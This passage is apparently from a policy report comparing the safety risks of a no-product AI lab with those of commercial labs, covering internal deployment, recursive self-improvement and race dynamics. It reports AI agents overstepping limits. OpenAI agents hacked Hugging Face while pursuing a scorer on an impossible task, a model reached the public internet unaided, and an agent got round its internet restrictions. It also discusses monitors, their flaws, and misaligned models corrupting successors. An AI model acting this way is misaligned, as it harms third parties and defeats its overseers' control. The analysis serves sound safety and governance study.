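Neither incident was catastrophic. Nobody appears to have died or been injured, and the damage came nowhere near the scale in SB 53's definition. A critic could also object that both incidents happened at a large commercial lab. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. If we compared the two labs only on their mid-2026 models, internal use would add little to the risk of either.

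But the outcome at Hugging Face depended a good deal on what the agents happened to be looking for. They were looking for information about a scorer, and had no use for a hospital's or a power company's computers. With the same skills and a different impossible task, they might have had a use for those computers. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That it might be the last is a guess, but OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot".

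It is harder to judge how much the lab's size mattered. A company that runs as many agents as OpenAI would have more incidents than a small lab even if its agents were no worse. OpenAI has also disclosed its incidents. The absence of known incidents at SSI is weak evidence, since SSI tells the public almost nothing.

The number of agents clearly made the Hugging Face attack worse. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some gathered information for the rest even when that meant failing their own task. A lab that runs 100 agents at a time may never see 700 of them join an attack. But the long-horizon model got onto the public internet on its own, so a small lab would still be exposed to that kind of failure.

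A small lab won't necessarily run few agents, because the number it can run depends on its computing power. A commercial lab has to use much of its computing power to serve customers. If two labs have the same chips and the same model, but the commercial one uses 60% of its chips to answer customers' requests, the lab with no products has two and a half times as many left for its own agents and experiments. That difference alone could lead it to have more internal incidents than the commercial lab over the same period.

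The other half of the reply is that 50 people who know one another would watch their agents more closely. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. Its staff saw most of the warning signs, but what one team knew in late May did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. That failure is much less likely in a company that small. A small lab can also decide more quickly to stop a test.

A lab with no products would have more trouble monitoring its models around the clock, which would strain a small staff just as security does. The attack on Hugging Face peaked on a Saturday, and the alert that finally led OpenAI to its own agents came on a Sunday. The person on duty also has to be able to recognise the problem. On Saturday 27 June, OpenAI had someone on call who looked into an alert and let the test continue.

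Any lab would also quickly reach the limit of what people can monitor closely. METR and Redwood sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days in total to study about 1,300 agent transcripts. If they had divided up the transcripts and read for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each, and the transcripts were extremely long. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A small lab would need automated monitoring too, which takes specialists to build and test well. Outside reviewers found flaws even in OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer, and the company says it has since fixed them, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

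Independent oversight is even harder for a small company. Stix and colleagues recommend that each lab set up a board to decide on internal deployment and a separate team to supervise it. In a lab of 50 people, the supervisors would probably be friends with the researchers they supervised, and might be supervising their own work.

Having no product therefore does little to reduce this risk. A small lab can benefit from having fewer agents and closer colleagues, but a small commercial lab could have both. SSI's advantage may also be temporary. Unless its staff grows as fast as the computing power it expects from the Nvidia deal, each employee will have far more machine activity to monitor.

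## Research automation without revenue

Much of the AI use in a lab without customers would be for AI research. This work carries its own danger, because this year's model can help build a far more capable one next year, and people may have less time to make the new one safe. A lab can do this research without customers, but it needs a great deal of compute. Selling access to a model uses compute but also pays for more.

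### How the loop works

The loop starts when a lab uses a model for AI research. The model writes training code, runs experiments and finds bugs. Together, the model and the lab's researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The lab then uses the same amount of compute as before to train a more capable model, which starts on the next improvement. If the new method also reduces the compute needed to run a model, the lab can run more copies at once.

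Software has improved quickly even with little help from AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Tom Davidson, who studies how abruptly AI might advance, guessed in a 2023 talk at Anthropic that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years, and compute the rest. He thought software might improve about ten times as fast once AI could do all of the research.

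People call this loop recursive self-improvement, but some use the term for any feedback and others only for a model that builds its successor without help. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the lab's staff and chips stayed the same, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

### When progress speeds up by itself

Each improvement in machine design may be harder to find than the last, so a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 would unquestionably follow. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research.

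The number *r* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. When a lab doubles the total research it has done (*Q*), the efficiency of its software (*S*) doubles *r* times, so *S* is proportional to *Q*^*r*.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast. To double *S*, the lab must multiply *Q* by 2^(1/*r*), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the research also goes twice as fast as it did one doubling earlier. Each doubling therefore takes

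2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the previous one. This is less than 1, and progress accelerates, whenever *r* is greater than 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

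With *r* = 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into the first 41 months. That is impossible, so at least one of its assumptions has to fail before then. Those assumptions are that people do none of the research and so never delay it, that no experiment has to wait for chips, that efficiency gains turn fully into faster research, and that *r* stays the same however good the software gets.

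Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition that also applies while people still do part of the research. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, which corresponds to *r*; how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable; and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. The simple rule about *r* is the special case where the second and third quantities multiply to 1.

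### How limited compute slows the loop

Researchers find out whether a new training method works by training models with it, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that step. If half of a project's time goes on experiments, AI that does everything else ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. More efficient software can make some experiments cheaper, but nobody knows how far AI labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, tried to estimate this from changes in the relative cost of staff and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

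Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the lab gets more chips. In that case, a lab whose automated researchers produced many good ideas at once could not benefit from them until it had its next data centre.

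AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can't make it more than twice as fast. If training consists of two equally costly steps and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can't fall by more than half. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly, and after that its help is worth much less. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow without becoming self-sustaining.

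### Sutskever's argument about research compute

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Sutskever argued that the gap between SSI and its rivals in compute for research was much smaller than the difference in fundraising suggested. He said that the rivals spend much of the money they raise on running models for customers, and that they also need engineers and salespeople for their products and have some of their researchers working on product features.

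In the earlier example, a commercial lab uses 60% of its chips to serve customers, so a no-product lab with the same chips has 2.5 times as much compute for research. If each lab has a computing budget of $5 billion a year, the no-product lab spends all $5 billion on research and the commercial lab spends $2 billion.

This probably overstates the advantage. The 60% is an invented figure, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. At that share, a no-product lab with equal compute would have less than twice as much for research. Extra compute also helps less without extra people. If computing makes up two thirds of research costs and salaries one third, then under a standard economic approximation, 2.5 times the compute yields about 1.8 times the research effort (2.5 to the power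 of ⅔).

Real budgets are also far from equal. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever replied that the larger labs split their compute among many projects and kinds of data, which is a reasonable point about a single project. If OpenAI divided $5.5 billion equally among six lines of research, each would get about $0.9 billion a year. SSI could match that for roughly three years if it spent everything it had raised on one idea, but it would have to choose the right idea.

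He also replied that important ideas have rarely needed the biggest computers. AlexNet used two graphics processors. The 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. Sutskever estimated that those 64 would equal about two of the processors available in 2025. Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how SSI could pick out the next transformer from 50 candidates without as much compute as its rivals. Sutskever agreed about the history, but thought SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach was right. He also accepted that building the best system takes much more.

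People did the research that produced AlexNet and the transformer. A lab could then manage with few chips because it needed them only for experiments. In an automated lab, the researchers also run on chips, so compute determines both how many researchers the lab has and how many experiments they can run. Sutskever's examples support the claim that a small lab can find a new idea, but they are much less reassuring for such a lab if its rivals have automated the search for ideas.

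### What revenue buys

A commercial lab gives up research compute to serve customers, but their payments can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop, in which a better model brings in more revenue, the revenue buys compute, and the compute improves the model. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening within individual companies.

The next table continues the invented example, with amounts in billions of dollars. The commercial lab's sales let it double its computing budget every year, and it still spends 40% of that budget on research. The no-product lab spends its whole computing budget on research, and its investors increase that budget by 25% a year.

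| Year | Commercial lab, research that year | No-product lab, research that year | Commercial lab, total so far | No-product lab, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 30.0 | 28.8 |

The commercial lab spends more on research from the third year and has spent more in total by the end of the fourth. Having no product therefore helps most if the decisive research happens soon. If the research loop became self-sustaining in the second year, the no-product lab would by then have done almost twice as much research as the commercial lab. If that took ten years, the commercial lab would be far ahead.

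Investors can change this outcome. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI labs still fund most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on investors' expectations as well as current sales. A lab with a famous founder can raise money on expectations alone, as SSI has. This works as long as investors stay patient, and they have less to judge a lab by when it has no sales.

A commercial lab also doesn't have to keep using 60% of its chips to serve customers. If automated research became valuable enough, the lab could raise prices, limit usage or stop selling its best model, and move the freed chips to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

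A later episode showed that a lab can quickly move chips between research projects. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of its possible cyber abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to training experiments on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Growth in experiments on other models offset about 85% of that drop. All of these chips were already used for research, so the episode is only indirect evidence about chips that serve customers. But it suggests that a commercial lab could close much of the gap in research compute fairly quickly if it were willing to lose the sales.

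### How much research AI already does

Nearly all the figures on research automation come from the labs themselves. The table gives the main ones from 2026.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic, with Claude models doing the rating |
| Working time of OpenAI's research agents for each day of human work | 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August | OpenAI |
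| Successful agent tasks of 4 to 8 hours that needed human intervention | Over half | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported from Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Anthropic's survey of its own staff |
| Productivity gain that technical workers reported from AI | 1.4 to 2 times | A METR survey, using the workers' own estimates |

Anthropic's 26% is the share of work at the fourth of five levels of automation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at the third level or higher; at the third, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. None had reached the fifth, where the AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement.

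To calculate the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. This method is a sensible way to cover a large company, but a systematic error in how Claude judges its own work could affect the entire index. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research became. Handing a quarter of the work to Claude would speed up research very little if the people doing the rest were the bottleneck.

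OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures how long agents ran. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as three days of research output, which would be much more impressive. An afternoon that an agent spends on a doomed approach counts toward the running time but may contribute nothing to the research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully describes the figure as the amount of work that OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

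OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company itself measured whether it had met the goal. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

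Agents do best on tasks with a clear score. Tom's Hardware reports an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The evidence on research judgement is weaker. In 64% of 129 cases, models chose a better next step than the human researcher, but Anthropic had picked those cases because the human's choice left room for improvement. Anthropic also hasn't published how much of its recent progress came from automated research and how much from extra compute, data and human research.

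Independent evidence is scarcer and more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies. Si and colleagues (2025) compared AI-generated research ideas with human ones, with more than 100 researchers taking part, and found that the AI's ideas rated well. Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI attempt four research projects by itself and found weaknesses in both its judgement and its execution. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give resident evaluators from other organisations access comparable to its employees', so more outside checks may follow.

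### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their condition and concluded that current AI research probably falls short of self-sustaining acceleration. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year, which gives a return to research of around 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses many tests to place models on a single scale. On these estimates, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

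Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, their productivity would have risen by an average of 9% per point (1.09 to the 16th power is about 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also think research effort as a whole rises by less than staff productivity, since labour is only one of its inputs.

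The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues review one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. If research inputs still grew only threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if AI had only doubled productivity, the top of the range in METR's survey, each point would have added about 4%, which is below both thresholds. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now that labs run so many agents, which would raise the threshold again.

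These numbers are also all averages over a period when AI was improving quickly. The latest models probably add more per point than the early ones, so the average could stay below the threshold for some time after the current figure has crossed it. In a research note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

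The research automation loop seems to exist and to have grown stronger since early 2025, but nobody has shown that it can sustain itself, and only the labs have the data that would settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. A lab with no products could publish these figures too, though it has little commercial reason to.

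### Why this hazard needs no customer

Every step of the research loop happens inside the lab. Customers only provide money, which investors can provide instead. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, the revenue terms drop out for a lab that earns nothing from better models, but its research loop can still pass the threshold if the remaining terms are large enough.

A model could speed up AI research without being good enough to sell. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that businesses pay for. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. They think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether code runs faster, while it is hard to check whether a business plan is good. A lab could therefore have a model that was superb at AI research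 but too unreliable for most office work. A commercial lab with such a model would keep getting complaints about the office work, whereas a lab with no products could concentrate on research.

The loop can also pass a fault from one model to the next. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised research model could distort safety experiments, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data that trains its successor. If the successor does the safety research on the next model, the fault could persist after the lab retires the model that introduced it. Apollo Research's scenarios, described earlier, begin in much the same way.

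Speed makes such faults harder to catch. A lab that needs three months to test a new model thoroughly can do so if it produces one every twelve months. If it produces one every two months, it has to slow down, test less or let AI do the testing. Rapid progress could also turn a small lead over other labs into a very large one, which Cunningham and colleagues expect would give one company or government far more power than its rivals. In principle, a lab can slow down more easily if it has no customers waiting for the next version.

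Commercial labs have published some figures on how they supervise this work. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. In the sample week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much compute. There are no comparable figures for SSI.

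### Whether SSI is running such a loop

Sutskever doesn't describe SSI as an attempt to automate AI research. He complained to Patel that everyone had become "locked into" the idea of self-improving AI because there were fewer ideas than companies. He thought it would be better to build an AI that robustly cares about sentient life.

But this is mainly a view about what the finished system should value, and a lab could use automated research to build such a system. The quick learner Sutskever has in mind, able to learn any job by doing it, could also learn AI research. Patel raised this possibility, and also suggested that copies of one model might take jobs across the economy and pool what they learned, until the model could do every job without any improvement in its software. Sutskever answered that broad deployment would probably bring rapid economic growth, but didn't address the automation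 of AI research. A lab that releases nothing can't benefit from copies learning across the economy, because that requires outside employers, but its model could still learn AI research by doing the lab's own.

Sutskever has not published his methods. He told Patel that he had opinions about the machine-learning principle that lets people learn so efficiently, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether SSI's approach makes automated research more or less useful there than at other labs.

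Sutskever appears to take the hazard seriously. As of 28 July 2026, the day after Nvidia announced its partnership with SSI, he was among the 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Willison, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Notebookcheck notes that the letter didn't call for a halt, and reports its claim that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague. The signature is evidence that Sutskever fears what the industry may do, but it doesn't show what SSI is doing.

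SSI could easily afford to automate much of its research by renting a commercial lab's agents, even if its own models are weak. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. Giving all 50 of SSI's employees $7,000 of AI a day for 250 working days would cost about $88 million a year, or 3% of the $3 billion that SSI had raised before the Nvidia deal.

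## Whether having no product eases competitive pressure

SSI's founders hope that having no product will let them work at their own pace. When Sutskever announced the company, he told Bloomberg that it would be "fully insulated" from having to deal with a large, complicated product and from being "stuck in a competitive rat race" (quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*). On its website, SSI promises to "scale in peace". The following year, Sutskever argued to Patel that companies in the market face difficult trade-offs, while a lab outside it can concentrate on research and "come out only when we are ready, and not before."

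This argument has some force. A lab with no product launch scheduled can spend a year fixing a serious fault without losing customers. But a lab can have other reasons to hurry, and some may be stronger for SSI than for its commercial rivals.

### Launch dates and safety work

Suppose a commercial lab has promised a model for 1 June and set aside April and May for safety tests. If training finishes a month late, the lab has to postpone the launch or do two months of tests in one. Postponing loses money, and everyone in the company can see the loss. The harm from a missed fault is uncertain, and much of it may fall on people outside the company.

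Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has made the cost of delaying a new model easier to estimate. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the business to investors. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months. If a company held back its next model for that long, customers might be able to download one about as good as its current model.

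Delay is also expensive because a lab's costs continue in the meantime. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $16.8 billion, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the commitment is about six years of revenue at that rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that many of these costs are fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models.

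Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. It also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These warnings are good evidence that Anthropic has a reason to hurry. But companies routinely list many risks in IPO filings, so the warnings are not evidence that it has ever cut a test short.

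The evidence about OpenAI is more direct. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, into one week to meet the May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Products can also compete with safety research for chips and staff. Sutskever co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to keep advanced AI controllable. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but the team sometimes struggled to get it, according to *Time*. Jan Leike, the other co-lead, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat" to "shiny products". JNS, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, also reports that OpenAI's turn towards products after ChatGPT left Sutskever's team with fewer resources.

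Leike and Sutskever had both fallen out with the company's leadership, so their account gives only one side. But a promise of 20% is specific, and the complaint fits what SSI was founded to avoid. Removing products may not have solved the problem, though. Safety researchers in a lab without customers still compete for chips with colleagues who want to train a more capable model. If those colleagues usually get priority, the safety team can end up just as short of chips.

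### Reasons to hurry without a product

A lab that expects the first superintelligence to bring enormous power or wealth has a reason to hurry even if it sells nothing before then. SSI has promised to keep safety ahead while advancing capabilities "as fast as possible", but it has published no rule for deciding when safety has fallen behind or what work it would then stop.

Sutskever's forecasts suggest less of a race than this might imply. He told Patel that he expects several companies to create very powerful AIs at roughly the same time. Competitors would push down prices and specialise, so that one company's AI might be best at litigation and another's at some other complicated work. If he is right, a company loses much less by finishing second than it would in a contest with one winner.

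But Sutskever also thinks the future could go well, at least for quite some time, if the first few such systems care about sentient life. A founder who believes that, and who thinks his own method is the most likely to produce a system that cares, has a moral reason to finish early, and having no customers doesn't weaken that reason. He might even feel justified in accepting some extra risk to beat a lab he considers careless.

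Investors are another source of pressure. In November 2025, Sutskever estimated that it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman, which means sometime between late 2030 and late 2045. If SSI had $8 billion in mid-2026 and spent a hypothetical $2 billion a year, its money would run out in mid-2030, before the earliest date in that range. By then it would have to persuade investors to fund more research, and some of them are reportedly already pressing for a product.

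In late September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that listing the company on the stock market during a period of rapid progress could push it to put investors' expectations ahead of safety (Raj 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*). He did not want OpenAI to "barrel, all guns blazing", towards a listing, but he thought waiting too long would be bad for the world. OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

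Revenue can make a lab less dependent on investors. Zvi calculates that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and that it had $131 billion on hand. Its founders also hold special shares that should let them largely control the company indefinitely. Such a lab can refuse an impatient investor more easily than one that needs another funding round to survive, although Anthropic's commitments to pay for chips limit that freedom somewhat. How well a lab can resist investor pressure therefore depends on who controls it and how long its money will last, as well as on whether it sells anything.

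### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

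The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5. All have chosen a safety level of 0.8, and one considers reducing its level by 0.01.

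- The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ 2, or 0.005. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* × *s*, or 0.4, so the team gains 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002.
- The team had a one-in-five chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. This costs 0.01 ÷ 5 = 0.002.

The gain and the cost are equal, so no team has a reason to move, and the risk of disaster is 20%. In general, the equilibrium level is

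*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. A sixth team reduces each team's chance of winning anyway to one in six, so extra risk costs it less. All six then cut their safety to 0.67, and the risk of disaster rises to 33%.

The next table applies the model's formulas to the same case with *μ* = 2. It also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's.

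| What teams know | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Six teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 44% | 51% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 45% | 50% | 67% |

More enmity always increases the risk in this model. The risk is also higher when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak can gamble on cutting precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut them to stay ahead. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters.

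SSI's silence most resembles the case in which teams know only their own capability, because its rivals can't tell how well it is doing. In the table, the results for that case are almost the same as those for full information. Sutskever told Patel that releasing a new kind of AI would give rivals useful information even if they couldn't tell how it worked, because they would know that something different was possible. In the model, that knowledge might increase or reduce *μ*, depending on whether the discovery made skill or haste more important.

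Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster. If *μ* is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. When capability matters less, adding teams increases the risk.

No team in the model sells anything before the race ends, although Armstrong and colleagues call a safe AI "successful and profitable". The pressure to cut safety comes entirely from wanting to win. If the model is roughly right, a race between five labs with no products could be just as dangerous as one between five commercial labs.

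Products could still affect the model's inputs. A commercial lab that stands to lose its customers might feel more enmity towards a winning rival. A lab with no business besides pursuing superintelligence might feel even more. The model can't show which lab would feel more, and it leaves out much about real labs, including repeated releases, regulators and the possibility of stopping halfway. It also assumes that one lab wins the whole prize, contrary to what Sutskever expects.

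### Adding a careful lab

So far every team has been equally willing to cut corners. SSI would presumably describe itself as different, which can be modelled by adding a sixth lab to the original five that chooses complete safety whatever the others do. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case, but their assumptions allow it. Here *μ* stays at 2 and *e* at 0.5, and nobody knows anyone's capability.

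If the other five kept their safety at 0.8, the newcomer would reduce the risk from 20% to about 18%. Taking every precaution would put it at a disadvantage, but it would still win about 9% of the time and would never cause a disaster.

But the other five labs have a reason to react. Each now has an 18% chance of winning instead of 20%, so it has less to lose by taking risks, and its gain from moving faster has fallen less than its potential loss. They cut their safety to about 0.76, which brings the total risk to about 22%, so the careful lab has made the race slightly more dangerous even though its own AI is perfectly safe.

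The increase in risk is small, and different assumptions could reverse it. A careful lab that was much more capable than the others would win often enough to reduce the risk. A careful lab might also reduce the risk by persuading its rivals to merge their projects, which Armstrong and colleagues consider the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. A lab that is far behind may not affect the leaders at all, and most of the 29 neolabs that *The Economist* counted may be that far behind.

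An ordinary sixth team raises the risk to 33%, but a careful one raises it only to 22%. A lab's care therefore matters a lot to anyone deciding how to regulate a lab that already exists. But the careful team is safe in this example because it has committed itself to complete safety, and having no product doesn't amount to such a commitment.

### What commercial labs did in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

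This is probably a case of competition overriding caution. But the new condition concerns how capable Anthropic's rivals are, not how much they sell, so a lab with no products that feared a less careful rival could use the same reasoning to keep going.

OpenAI then showed that a company with large sales could stop work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training by reward) intended for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned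 for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

By November, Zvi's newsletter listed GPT-6.2 Astra among the new arrivals, so OpenAI's customers got a later version within about two months of the cancelled launch. OpenAI may have fixed the fault in that time, or it may have decided that it couldn't wait any longer because of competition.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, companies coordinate the pace of development, and governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Raj reports that, for Altman, pacing means "we push safety and alignment ahead of capabilities", which is close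 to SSI's own promise.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's filing clarified the limits of its offer. Zvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone, because it considers everything beyond the evaluators pointless unless the whole industry joins in. He also reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A company can consistently want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. In the race model, each team would prefer all of them to take more precautions, but none gains by being the only one to do so.

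Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, also argued that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first, and he called for more coordination between companies and governments, according to Singh.

These events show that a lab with revenue can still hold back. OpenAI gave up or delayed sales more than once, and it could afford to partly because customers kept paying for the models already on the market. But the pauses came after its agents had caused trouble that was hard to ignore, and in the Hugging Face case the victim had already made the break-in public. The pauses are weaker evidence that a commercial lab would stop for a danger that only its own staff knew about.

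They also can't show whether a no-product lab would have done better. SSI has not announced a pause, and nobody outside the company knows whether it has ever had a reason for one. It has no customers to lose if it stopped training for six months, but its employees and investors would still have to accept the delay.

Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that fierce competitors would begin to collaborate on safety and that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" once their systems started to feel powerful. He also expected them to converge on similar strategies for making AI safe. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators fits the first prediction, and OpenAI's pauses fit the second. If this continues, the market may put less pressure on labs than the one SSI was founded to escape. But Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same year, so the trend is mixed.

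### What a commercial lab has to lose

Selling to the public can also make a company more careful. Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, business and finances. It also acknowledged that people might sue it for harm caused by its models. A safety manager at a commercial lab can cite these risks to colleagues who care only about sales.

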